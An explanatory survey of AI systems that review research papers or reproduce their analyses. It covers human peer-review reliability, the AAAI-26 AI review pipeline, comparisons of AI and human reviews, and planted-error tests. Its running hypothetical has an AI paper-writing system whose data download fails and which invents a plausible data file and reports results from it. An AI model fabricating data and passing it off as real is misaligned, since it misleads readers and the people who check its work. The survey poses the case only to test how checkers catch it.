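# AI referees and automated reproduction as checks on AI-generated research

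## What checking a research paper involves

Checking a research paper means finding out whether its claims should be believed. Scientists have mostly left this to peer review, in which other researchers in the field read a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. AI systems can now write whole papers far faster than people can read them, and researchers have built other AI systems to check papers. Some of these, called AI referees, are language models or systems built on them that read a paper and write a review. Others search papers for mistakes or rerun a paper's analysis. How much to rely on these systems depends on how accurate each one is and whether several together catch much more than one alone.

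An invented case gives an idea of the work. An AI system writes an economics paper about a childcare subsidy that some American states introduced and others did not. In the paper's account, the system downloaded several years of employment data from the US Census Bureau and found that the subsidy raised mothers' employment by 15 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.02. (If the subsidy did nothing, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in fifty.) The case fills out an example that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, pose as a test for automated checkers. Their method, a two-way fixed effects regression, fits an equation of this form:

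employment in state *s* and year *t* = *a*ₛ + *b*ₜ + *β* × subsidy + error

Here *a*ₛ is the state's usual level of employment, *b*ₜ is the effect on employment of whatever happened to the whole country that year, and "subsidy" is 1 where the subsidy is in force and 0 elsewhere. The 15 points are the estimate of *β*.

Suppose the download failed, and the system made up a plausible file of numbers and carried on. Someone who only reads the paper has almost no chance of noticing, because the tables look just as they would with real data. Rerunning the code doesn't help much either, since it will produce the same 15 points from the same made-up file. A checker can expose the fault only by getting a new copy of the data from the Census Bureau, or by reading the code closely enough to see where the numbers came from.

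A paper's code may differ from its text. Suppose the paper describes an analysis of all fifty states, but the code drops twelve of them. Rerunning the code would reproduce the published number without revealing the mismatch. Comparing the code with the text would reveal it. So would writing new code from the paper's description, because the new code would include all fifty states and probably produce a different number.

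A wrong statistical test is easier to spot by reading the paper. Mothers in the same state share an economy and a government, so an analysis that treats them as unrelated cases will produce too small a p-value and thus overstate the evidence. An expert who finds nothing about this in the methods section will ask about it. Someone can then reanalyse the data with a sounder method and see whether the p-value stays at 0.02 or rises to 0.3.

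The conclusion may also go further than the results support. For example, the abstract may state that childcare subsidies raise employment when the analysis covers only one subsidy in one country over a few years. A careful reader can catch this without a computer by comparing the abstract with the tables.

A paper with none of these faults can still be wrong. The 15-point result may be a fluke of those states and years, and checking that requires new data.

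### The kinds of check

Peer review is the broadest of these checks. A reviewer judges whether the work is sound, new and important, then recommends accepting or rejecting it. Error detection is narrower. The checker looks for mistakes and reports where they are, but doesn't judge the paper's worth. Both are usually text-only checks, meaning the checker reads the paper without running any code or calculations. In an executed check, the checker runs code or a calculation and compares the output with the results printed in the paper.

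Reproduction is the main kind of executed check. In *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics*, Dreber and Johannesson (2023) define reproduction as testing a result on the same data and replication as testing it on new data, a distinction that much of the field now uses. Their definition of reproduction covers rerunning the original code, rebuilding the analysis from the paper's description without that code, and checking robustness by making other reasonable analytical choices with the same data. A replication may copy the original design or test the same hypothesis with a different one. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility more narrowly, as using the original code as well as the original data, so rebuilding the analysis without that code would not count.

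An AI checker can rerun a paper's code, which tests whether the code yields the printed numbers, or rebuild the analysis from the paper's description, which tests whether the paper describes what the authors did. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents, language models that can write and run code by themselves, can rebuild an analysis. The agents get the data, a description of the methods and the results tables with every number blanked out, and have to fill the tables in. When a number is wrong, another model traces the cause. One of the causes on its list is a mismatch between the paper and the authors' own code, which was the fault in the fifty-state example.

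Passing one of these checks is weak evidence of passing the next. Dreber and Johannesson recount a 1986 attempt to reproduce 54 macroeconomics papers, in which the investigators obtained both data and code for only nine and could reproduce two. Reproduction rates have improved since, at least where journals require authors to share data and code. Brodeur, Ankel-Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Reproducibility and Robustness of Empirical Economics and Political Science Research*, reran the analyses of 110 recent articles from leading journals with that requirement and reproduced more than 85% of the published claims. But when the team varied the analysis, only 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant. Success rates have been lower still for replication. A large project repeated 100 psychology studies on new data; 97 of the original studies had reported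 a significant result, but only 35 of the repeats found one in the same direction.

### Scoring a checker

A checker can miss an error or report one that isn't there, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these failures. Suppose a checker goes through 1,000 statements from a set of papers, and 100 of the statements contain an error. The counts below are made up.

| | Statement has an error | Statement has none | Total |
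|---|---|---|---|
| Checker reports an error | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Checker reports nothing | 30 | 810 | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real errors that the checker finds, here 70 of 100, or 70%. Precision is the share of its reported errors that are real, here 70 of 160, or about 44%. The false alarm rate is the share of error-free material in which it reports an error, here 90 of 900, or 10%.

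None of the three measures means much alone. A checker that flagged every statement would have perfect recall and be useless. Precision also depends on how common errors are. If only 10 of the 1,000 statements were wrong, the same checker, with the same recall and false alarm rate, would find 7 of them and raise 99 false alarms. Its precision would fall below 7%, and whoever followed up its reports would spend nearly all their time on false alarms. So a precision figure measured on papers with many errors does not apply to papers with few.

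Recall is also hard to measure, because it requires knowing every error in a paper, and nobody knows that for an ordinary paper. Researchers get round this by putting known errors into a paper and counting how many the checker finds. This gives a clear figure, but the planted errors may not resemble the ones authors make. Measuring precision on real papers takes more labour, because an expert has to judge each reported error.

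### How well human reviewers do

An AI checker's performance should be compared with that of human reviewers. The best-known evidence on human reviewing comes from NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, which has twice sent a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees.

In the 2014 experiment, two committees reviewed the same 166 papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021), in which the two program chairs revisit the experiment, reports that both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, so each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203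 papers (23.0%), and that 50.6% of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other.

The two committees agreed more often than they would have by chance. Two committees accepting papers at random, at the same rate, would have split on about 35% of them and disagreed on about 77% of the acceptances. Many of the splits concerned borderline papers. The people who made the recommendations had marked which decisions could have gone either way, and if those count as agreement, the share of split decisions drops from 23.0% to 16.0%. Still, the committees reached unanimous but opposite verdicts on 24 papers. *The Review Lottery* (2026), a study of review noise at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, simulated pairs of committees and found about the same rate of disagreement as the 2021 experiment.

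Cortes and Lawrence trace the inconsistency to the reviewers' scores. They split each score into a part shared by all reviewers of a paper, a part for how harsh or generous the reviewer usually is, and a remainder for the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they removed habitual harshness, the shared and personal parts had almost equal variances (1.28 and 1.27). They also compared the scores with citations seven years later and found some correlation among rejected papers but none among accepted ones. They conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

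These results are mostly evidence about reviewers' taste. In 2021 the conference took any paper that either committee had accepted, unless it had a fatal flaw, and only four papers were rejected under that exception. So most of the 203 split decisions were probably not cases of one committee catching a serious mistake that the other had missed. The planted-error studies are better evidence of how well reviewers find errors, and they reflect worse on reviewers.

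The classic study of how well peer reviewers find errors took place at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) took three published reports of randomised trials, inserted nine major and five minor errors into each, and sent all three to 607 of the journal's reviewers. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. They found about one in five of the minor errors, according to figures in Houghton's *Keep calm and carry on* (2022). The error they caught most often was biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns people to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

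Training reviewers made little difference. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report on the same trial, compares reviewers who had a day's workshop or a self-teaching package with reviewers who had neither. On the next paper, the trained groups found about three major errors and the untrained group about two. Six months later the benefit was no longer apparent.

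The reviewers behind these numbers were unpaid and knew that the papers belonged to a study, so they may have made more or less effort than usual. Some may also have stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn the paper. *The peer review drugs don't work*, by former *BMJ* editor Richard Smith in Times Higher Education, describes another *BMJ* test that illustrates this. Smith's team put eight errors into a 600-word paper and sent it to 300 reviewers. The median reviewer found two, nobody found more than five, and a fifth found none. One of the 300 later wrote to Times Higher Education that their review had named three fatal flaws out of several and offered a fuller list if the editors wanted one. A count of reported errors will understate what such a reviewer noticed.

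Stopping early explains only part of why reviewers miss errors. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no reason to stop early, and in the 2008 results they found fewer errors than those who did. Reviewers also miss faults that they could catch just by reading attentively. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites a test with a fictitious manuscript in which 68% of reviewers failed to see that the results did not support the conclusions, a fault much like the overreaching abstract in the childcare case. Human recall therefore seems to be low, though the exact figure is uncertain. The *BMJ* trial does not show how precise human reviewers are, because the researchers scored the planted errors and did not measure how many of the reviewers' other complaints were mistaken.

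### Why people are automating the work, and the worry about it

Reviewing was under strain before AI systems began writing papers in bulk, and the strain has grown. According to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026), the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26) received nearly 29,000 submissions from 75,000 authors, about twice as many submissions as the year before. The organisers tripled the reviewing committee to 28,000 people, which a conference cannot do every year, and had an AI system write one review of each of the 22,977 papers that went forward.

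When AI systems write papers, people may never check them. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had AI systems produce 1,000 economics papers between January and April 2026, and lacked the resources to have people review them all. They used AI checkers instead, but point out that someone then has to check the checkers.

If one AI check is unreliable, running several may help less than expected.

1. A further check adds assurance only if it fails separately from the earlier ones, so that it catches some of the faults they missed.
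2. AI checkers learn from much the same text, by similar methods, and pick up similar habits. So do the AI systems that write the papers.
3. Checkers with that much in common will tend to miss the same faults.
4. So a paper that has passed many AI checks may be little safer than a paper that has passed one.

Two checkers that each miss 30 faults in 100 will together miss only 9 if their failures are unrelated, but all 30 if they miss the same ones. AI systems clearly share much of their training, but whether, and how much, this makes them miss the same faults is an empirical question.

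There is some reason to take it seriously. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, found a 21% overlap between the criticisms of two AI reviewers of a paper, against 3% for two human reviewers. But this doesn't show that AI reviewers miss the same problems, and two checkers who agree may both be right or both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that pick papers by the number of references. Their decisions would match, but the match would be no evidence that they had chosen well. In the childcare case, suppose the system that wrote the paper had learned from thousands of published articles to treat mothers in the same state as unrelated cases. An AI referee that had learned from the same articles might see nothing odd in the 0.02, and a second and third referee might pass it too.

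## How an AI referee reads a paper, and how readers rate its reports

The simplest AI referee is a language model asked to review a paper. Early trials produced poor reviews, so newer systems divide the work into stages. The largest deployment so far covered the 22,977 papers at AAAI-26. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe how they built the system used there and what the conference's authors and reviewers thought of its reviews.

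### Inside the AAAI-26 system

The system started from the PDF of each paper and went through these steps.

1. A separate program, olmOCR, converted the PDF into plain text that spelled out equations and tables in code. In early tests the language model had misread both when it had only the PDF, so the team gave it the two versions together.
2. The model, OpenAI's GPT-5, examined the paper in five stages, each with its own instructions and with the results of the earlier stages to hand. The "story" stage asked whether the paper addressed a real gap and whether the evidence supported its main claim. The "presentation" stage dealt with clarity. The "evaluations" stage covered datasets, comparisons and statistics, and the "correctness" stage covered equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables. In both of these the model could write and run Python code to test a formula or a calculation.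 The "significance" stage compared the paper with earlier work, which the model found by searching the web. Its instructions told it to use only work that had passed peer review.
3. The model combined its findings into a first draft with fixed sections, including a synopsis, strengths, weaknesses and references. The review gave no score and did not recommend accepting or rejecting the paper.
4. The model reread the draft against the paper and listed unsupported claims, factual mistakes and incomplete citations.
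5. It revised the draft to deal with that list.
6. A smaller model, o4-mini, looked through the final review for offensive language, signs of bias, clues to the authors' identity and missing sections. Members of the team then read every review that it had flagged.

o4-mini did the last step without access to the paper, so it could not check whether a criticism was right. Only the self-critique compared the review with the paper, and the model that wrote the draft also did the self-critique.

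The system also had no access to the authors' data, so it mostly checked the text and did some calculations. In the childcare case from the previous section, it might have noticed that the analysis treated mothers in the same state as independent observations. It could also have recomputed the p-value from the printed estimate and standard error. It would almost certainly have missed the made-up employment figures.

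The run took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating the computing. To see whether the model was inventing references, the team drew 100 reviews at random and checked all 1,356 citations in them. Every cited work existed, and the only mistake was one wrong venue. The stages seem to have helped, because the full system found more planted errors than GPT-5 did with a single prompt.

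### What the conference's authors and reviewers thought

Each AI review was labeled and appeared beside at least two human reviews. Biswas and colleagues invited authors and committee members to rate individual human and AI reviews by scoring their agreement with a series of statements from −2 to 2. They received 5,834 responses.

The AI reviews did better on six of the nine criteria. Their largest leads were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61), suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54) and to the research design (0.49), and being thorough (0.48). They did worse on the other three criteria. Respondents thought that AI reviews gave more weight to minor issues (by 0.38 points), contained more technical errors of their own (0.22) and made more wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Length may explain why AI reviews both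 found and made more errors, since a long review that raises many points has more chances to do both.

These averages need some caution because people chose whether to respond and knew which reviews came from the AI system. Authors also supplied about 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, with committee members supplying the rest. If authors rate human reviewers more harshly than committee members do, because those reviewers might get their papers rejected, part of the overall gap reflects who answered. The differences were larger among authors than among committee members.

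When asked about the AI reviews alone, 53.9% of respondents found them useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the review had changed their view of the paper.

In written comments, people most often complained that the AI reviews judged novelty and importance badly. They also complained about nitpicking, excessive length, misreadings of the paper and a shallow grasp of particular fields. One author wrote that the AI review raised almost all the necessary concerns but read more like an exhaustive checklist than a judgement about which of them mattered.

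### Rating each criticism separately

A rating of a whole review can hide a few bad criticisms among many good ones. Kim and colleagues avoided this by having scientists rate one criticism at a time. They used 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. The official peer reviews and the pre-review manuscripts were public for all 82. Three AI systems, built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, reviewed the same manuscripts. The systems could open the supplementary files and any code the authors had submitted, and could search the web except for the publishers' sites, where they might have found the finished paper or its reviews.

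The team divided the reviews into 2,960 criticisms. Forty-five scientists, matched to papers in their own subfields, spent 469 hours rating the criticisms in three steps. They first judged whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 (not worth including) to 2 (an insight that would meaningfully improve the paper). If it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. A criticism passed all three steps only if it was correct, had the top significance rating and came with enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewers for each paper.

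| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms tended to be more important. That advantage put GPT-5.2 clearly ahead of the best human on the combined measure. The other two were statistically indistinguishable from the best human, and all three scored higher than the worst.

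GPT-5.2's lead is less secure than it looks because it depends heavily on the significance ratings, on which the scientists agreed least. When two of them rated the same criticisms, they gave the same significance rating 59.9% of the time, compared with 85.8% for correctness. The scientists also knew which reviews came from AI systems.

The AI reviewers could raise at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers had no limit and averaged 8.8. The limit may well have helped the AI systems, since a reviewer who must stop at five will probably leave out the typos and minor queries that lower a human reviewer's average. Kim and colleagues, however, describe it as a stricter test for the AI systems. The top-rated humans produced 544 criticisms that passed all three steps, about twice GPT-5.2's 259. (Both counts include some criticisms twice, because two scientists rated them.) When the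 scientists compared whole reviews, they thought GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the best human in 48.6% of cases. The other two AI reviewers did so in a little over 30% each.

Kim and colleagues sorted 260 written comments by scientists about the AI reviewers' weaknesses into 16 types. The most common, with 54 comments, was ignorance of a field's norms. In one case, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not documenting its analysis fully enough for outsiders to reproduce it. This was true, but the scientist who rated the criticism called it irrelevant because collaborations at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep such material internal and aren't expected to publish it with each paper. Another 46 comments were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

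The third most common type, with 37 comments, was misreading, in which the AI reviewer said that something was missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, criticised a study of future air quality in China for failing to correct a known bias in climate models, although the paper had a calibration procedure for this, with its own equation. Kim and colleagues blame the amount of material an AI reviewer has to work through. When the paper, supplements, code and search results exceed what the model can hold at once, the system summarises them and loses details.

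The AI reviewers did best on laborious checks. The scientists praised them most often for statistical rigour (45 comments), and 28 comments concerned their reading of the authors' code. On a paper about using neural networks to model electrons in solids, GPT-5.2 was the only reviewer to notice that the central formula differed between the main text and the algorithm. The scientist who rated this comment was impressed and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes so long.

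Of the AI reviewers' criticisms, 26% did not appear in any human review of the same paper, and 82% of those were correct. The AI-only criticisms were somewhat less likely to be highly significant than those humans had also made. A single AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points in a given human's review, roughly the same share as a second human reviewer (26%). An author who wants to hear every objection a reviewer might raise therefore needs both AI and human reviews.

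### A contest with paid reviewers

King and Worthington (2026) make the strongest claim for AI referees in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. Journal reviewers are usually unpaid and short of time, so to compare AI with humans working in good conditions, they used rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to give academics detailed feedback on drafts before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey about their review, 88% rated its quality as high or very high.

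The sample consisted of all 124 eligible papers submitted between 2019 and 2026, with 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the matched condition, it got the anonymised manuscript and the same guidelines as the human reviewers, but no tools. In the tuned condition, it got a prompt written for the task and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per paper. Its instructions were to look for earlier work that the authors had missed, cite only what it had found, and begin with the two or three most important problems. The last instruction addresses AAAI-26 respondents' complaints about poor prioritising.

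The main judge was GPT-5.5, which King and Worthington chose because it comes from a different developer. It compared the human and AI reviews of each paper twice, once in each order, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), the tuned AI review won all 132 comparisons that had a winner. In the other two, the judge changed its choice when the order changed.

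The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 gives the fullest account of the scores in *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026). Out of 10, the tuned reviews averaged 8.7 and the human reviews 6.0. The gaps were widest in two areas that require extra work from a reviewer. For suggesting sources, the AI reviews scored 9.55 and the human ones 4.73. For comments on figures and tables, the scores were 7.57 and 2.95, partly because many human reviewers had written nothing about them. Claude won every comparison on sources with web search, but only 62% without it. Search doesn't account for most of the overall lead, though, since the matched reviews still averaged slightly above 8.

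Such lopsided wins could mean that the judge was responding to something other than quality. King and Worthington ran a series of tests to check this, and 新智元 reports the results.

- Length did not explain the result. The AI review won all 44 comparisons in which the two reviews were about equally long.
- Nor did style, at least in the sense of wording. Claude rewrote the human reviews in its own manner without changing their arguments, and they still lost every time. Their average score slipped from 5.93 to 5.87.
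- Weak human reviews were not dragging down the rest. When the researchers took the best-rated 40% and chose the 28 pairs with the closest scores, the human reviewers still won none.
- Claude might have seen the published versions of older papers in training. If so, it should have reviewed those papers better than recent ones. The matched reviews scored 8.2 on papers from 2022 or earlier and 8.1 on papers from 2025 and 2026.
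- Claude and GPT also took turns as reviewer and judge. In 416 comparisons the AI review won more than 90% of the time, whichever model was judging.

The style test addresses only part of the worry about an AI judge, because rewriting a human review changes how it makes its points but not which points it makes. A judge that prefers the kinds of criticism language models tend to make would still favour the AI review. Li (2026) raises this objection in *Is AI review better than human review?*, citing an argument that AI systems think alike.

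King and Worthington had three former editors of leading journals compare ten randomly selected pairs of reviews, without telling them that AI had written any. The editors chose the AI review in 26 of their 30 judgements, and one of them chose it every time. This is good evidence that the preference for AI reviews isn't limited to language models, though it comes from only three people and ten pairs.

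GPT-5.5 essentially always chose the AI review, so its 87% agreement with the editors is just the rate at which they chose it too (26 out of 30). 新智元 emphasizes that the editors agreed with one another only 80% of the time, but a judge that picked the AI review every time without reading anything would have matched GPT-5.5's 87%.

Other criticisms concern the sample and the judging. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, reports complaints from several researchers that nearly all the papers were quantitative, that the editors were probably not experts in the papers' subjects, and that a language model drew up the categories for comparing the reviews. The last complaint may be wrong, since Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, describes the seven categories as rapidPeer's own and says GPT-5.5 decided only which of them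 applied to each paper. Erz also credits King and Worthington for running many robustness checks and discussing the study's limits openly.

### Studies in which human reviewers did better

Other comparisons have favoured human reviewers. In *How do authors want to use AI for review?* (Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi, 2026), published in *EMBO Reports*, researchers compared the human and AI reviews they had received of their manuscripts. Li reports that they rated the human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. Most wanted to use AI to check their own work before submitting it and did not want it to replace human reviewers.

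King and Worthington mention a study by Rajakumar and colleagues (2026) of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers made more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT did. *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) covered 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal. In that study, however, two editors who did not know which reviews were AI-written rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

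Li concludes that authors and reviewers, when asked, generally do not say AI reviews are better. This seems too strong. The AAAI-26 survey is by far the largest of these studies, and the authors it surveyed preferred the AI reviews on most criteria, as Li acknowledges. The AAAI-26 papers came from computer science, while Lemberger and colleagues surveyed authors in the life sciences, where a reviewer may need more knowledge from outside the paper. The AI systems differed too, and results for a pipeline that reads a paper in five stages may not carry over to a chatbot with one prompt.

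### What a preference shows about correctness

The studies also used different kinds of judges, and what a judge's preference can show depends on what the judge knows. Suppose an AI referee complains that the childcare paper treated mothers in the same state as unrelated cases, but an appendix corrects for this. An editor who sees the review but not the paper can't tell that the complaint is false, and may even think better of the review because the complaint is specific and technical. King and Worthington's three editors were in this position because they had not read the manuscripts.

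Authors know their papers well enough to spot a false complaint at once. But they have a stake in the outcome, and Li concedes that they may prefer the review that would mean less work for them. Independent experts who have read the paper, like the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study, are probably the best judges, but they are also the most expensive.

Comparing two reviews cannot reveal a mistake that both reviewers missed. If neither reviewer notices that a paper's employment data are made up, readers will still rate one review above the other.

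King and Worthington went beyond simple preference in two ways. First, they gave the judge the full manuscript along with the reviews. Dolan reports that it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. Second, they checked the reviews' statements about each paper against the paper itself, this time using the matched AI reviews, which Claude had written without tools. A model checked each statement and marked it wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it, as when a reviewer complained of missing robustness checks that were in section 5.

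By this test, the human reviewers were wrong in 152 of 956 checks (15.9%) and Claude in 57 of 1,039 (5.5%). At least one wrong statement appeared in 64.2% of the human reviews and 37.1% of Claude's. The checking model seems reliable. People who checked 90 of its verdicts agreed with 87, and in the other three it had wrongly marked Claude down. It also flagged all 258 statements that the researchers had deliberately reversed and none of the true statements mixed in with them.

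Kim and colleagues' best human reviewers were wrong less often than any of the AI systems, which seems to contradict this result, but both findings can be right. The 92.3% in their study is for the best reviewer of each paper, whom the scientists who did the rating chose afterwards. The worst human reviewers were less accurate than the AI systems. Claude Opus 4.8 is also a later model than the three that Kim and colleagues tested.

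The studies also measured different things. King and Worthington's test detects false statements about what a paper contains. It does not detect criticisms that are accurate but misguided, such as GPT-5.2's complaint that the particle physics paper omitted certain details. Such criticisms were the most common kind of weakness in Kim and colleagues' study. The 5.5% figure is therefore good evidence that Claude rarely misdescribes a paper, but much weaker evidence that an author should act on its advice.

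### Replacing reviewers or helping them

Most of these researchers want AI referees to work alongside human ones. Biswas and colleagues argue that the two have complementary strengths. Kim and colleagues call AI reviewers complements to human reviewers, not substitutes, partly because AI reviews overlap with one another, so an all-AI panel would offer fewer perspectives. Lemberger and colleagues would have authors use AI before peer review begins.

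King and Worthington note that earlier researchers recommended AI only as a supplement, but they argue that its reviews are now better by every measure they could construct. They did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers, or what would happen to science if journals switched to AI reviewing. They worry, among other things, that such a switch could narrow the range of research and give a few AI companies a great deal of influence. They also acknowledge a conflict of interest because they helped to create and run rapidPeer, though their results are not favorable to it.

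Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, distinguishes between helping authors improve a paper and helping an editor decide what to publish. Turner thinks the Harvard results make the usual division of labour look too cautious for the first job, but would leave the second to an accountable person. RapidPeer's reviewers had only the first job, and the AAAI-26 pilot's reviews made no recommendations, so neither the contest nor the pilot gives evidence about the second.

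The existing evidence on the second job is discouraging, though it comes from older models. In *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, a study of 300 manuscripts submitted to ophthalmology journals, human reviewers recommended rejecting 73% of the manuscripts, while ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended rejecting 2%. A referee that recommends rejecting so few papers is little help to an editor who must turn most of them away, even if its suggestions are good.

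Li's main objection is that nobody has tested AI reviews in an ordinary review cycle, where authors must answer every point before a journal will accept their paper. Authors at AAAI-26 could ignore the AI review, and rapidPeer's feedback was advice on a draft. Twenty extra minor criticisms become a burden when each requires a written reply and perhaps another analysis. Li recalls an AI review with more than 30 bullet points and dreads having to answer one like it. The AAAI-26 complaints about nitpicking and length suggest that the worry is reasonable, though none of this shows that AI reviews would make the ordinary cycle worse.

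Under one of King and Worthington's proposals, as Turner describes it, journals could publish an official reviewing prompt and require authors to submit the resulting AI review with their paper, along with a letter explaining any remaining disagreements. Authors would answer the AI before submission and could keep revising until few objections were left. They would also learn how to satisfy one particular AI referee, which may not be the same as making the paper more accurate.

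## How many planted errors AI referees find

Unlike readers' preferences, planted errors can reveal mistakes that every reviewer of a paper missed. In *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), Liu and Shah tested language models on 13 short papers, each with a planted error. GPT-4 found the error in 7 of them, and the eight other models found none. The 2026 tests use full-length papers and newer models, which found anywhere from almost none of the errors to 99% of them. A score therefore means little without some idea of how the test worked.

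### How a test works

A full planted-error test has five steps.

1. The researchers choose a real paper, ideally one that came out after the models' training ended, so that no model can remember the original.
2. They alter a passage to introduce an error, and record what they changed.
3. The AI referee reviews the altered paper without knowing about the change.
4. A person or another language model compares the review with the record. The referee gets credit only for identifying that particular error, so a vague complaint about the statistics doesn't count.
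5. The referee reviews an unaltered copy, and the researchers check whether the problems it reports there are real.

Many tests don't include an unaltered copy of the paper, so they can't detect a referee that reports errors in every paper. Some models come close to doing that. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open-weight models whether published articles contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B reported them in almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B did so in more than 90% of the articles from six of the eight journals. The researchers checked 30 articles and found the alleged error plausible in only two.

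In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) carried out all five steps on 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints (papers posted online before peer review). They made one clean copy and three altered copies of each paper. Nearly every altered copy had four errors: one in what the paper said about its sources, one in its numbers, one in its mathematics and one of a more general kind, such as a contradiction between two sections. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so there were 357 errors in total. A language model proposed each change, and a program rejected proposals that left the text unchanged or stopped the paper from compiling.

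Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in psychology papers, some by deleting text. The last example below is Litvak's, and the other four come from the astrophysics papers.

| Type of error | Original | Altered version | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | Earlier work set an upper bound on the energy of cosmic-ray protons | Earlier work set a lower bound | The cited work, or general knowledge of the field |
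| Numbers | A 200-fold speedup cuts a calculation from about 13 hours to 4 minutes | From about 13 hours to 6 minutes | 13 hours divided by 200 is 3.9 minutes |
| Mathematics | γ² = 1/(1 − v²) | γ² = 1/√(1 − v²) | The first is a standard formula in special relativity |
| General | τ is the duration of the expanding phase | τ is the duration of the contracting phase | Other passages call the phase expanding |
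| Omission | A sentence explains how the authors calculated their main measure | No such sentence | A reader has to notice that the explanation is missing |

### Which errors referees find

Litvak, working with Claude, drew up a list of 62 kinds of error in experimental psychology, from statistical slips to unjustified causal claims, and planted ten errors in each of ten papers. The first version of the test was too easy for the models, so Litvak made the errors subtler, and found that planting a good one often required removing something from the paper.

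On the final version, GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71 of the 100. Reviewer3, a commercial reviewing service, found the fewest, 30. The systems missed partly different errors, so together they found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions. For example, Litvak had removed from one paper the authors' disclosures about preregistration (publishing the plan of a study before running it) and their statement that they had reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

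Litvak is right that a careful reviewer would ask about a missing disclosure, though it is a milder fault than a wrong number, and a referee who doesn't mention it has not necessarily misread the paper. Models also did badly at identifying missing text in AbsenceBench, an earlier test that Litvak cites, even though they had both the original document and the shortened one.

Zubeldia and colleagues graded the errors they planted as subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle numerical error might change the second decimal place of a result in the abstract, while a blatant one might give percentages that add up to 115. They tested twelve systems, including general-purpose models with different prompts, the coding agent Claude Code, and their own multi-stage referee, Skepthical. Two small open-weight models that other teams had trained for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors. The table gives average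 detection rates for the rest.

| Type of error | Astrophysics: subtle | Clear | Blatant | Machine learning: subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 8.7% | 13.1% | 24.3% | 21.5% | 31.1% | 51.9% |
| Numbers | 53.6% | 58.7% | 72.0% | 57.0% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
| Mathematics | 47.3% | 40.4% | 59.3% | 54.8% | 58.5% | 64.4% |
| General | 53.5% | 41.0% | 69.3% | 71.1% | 45.2% | 80.7% |

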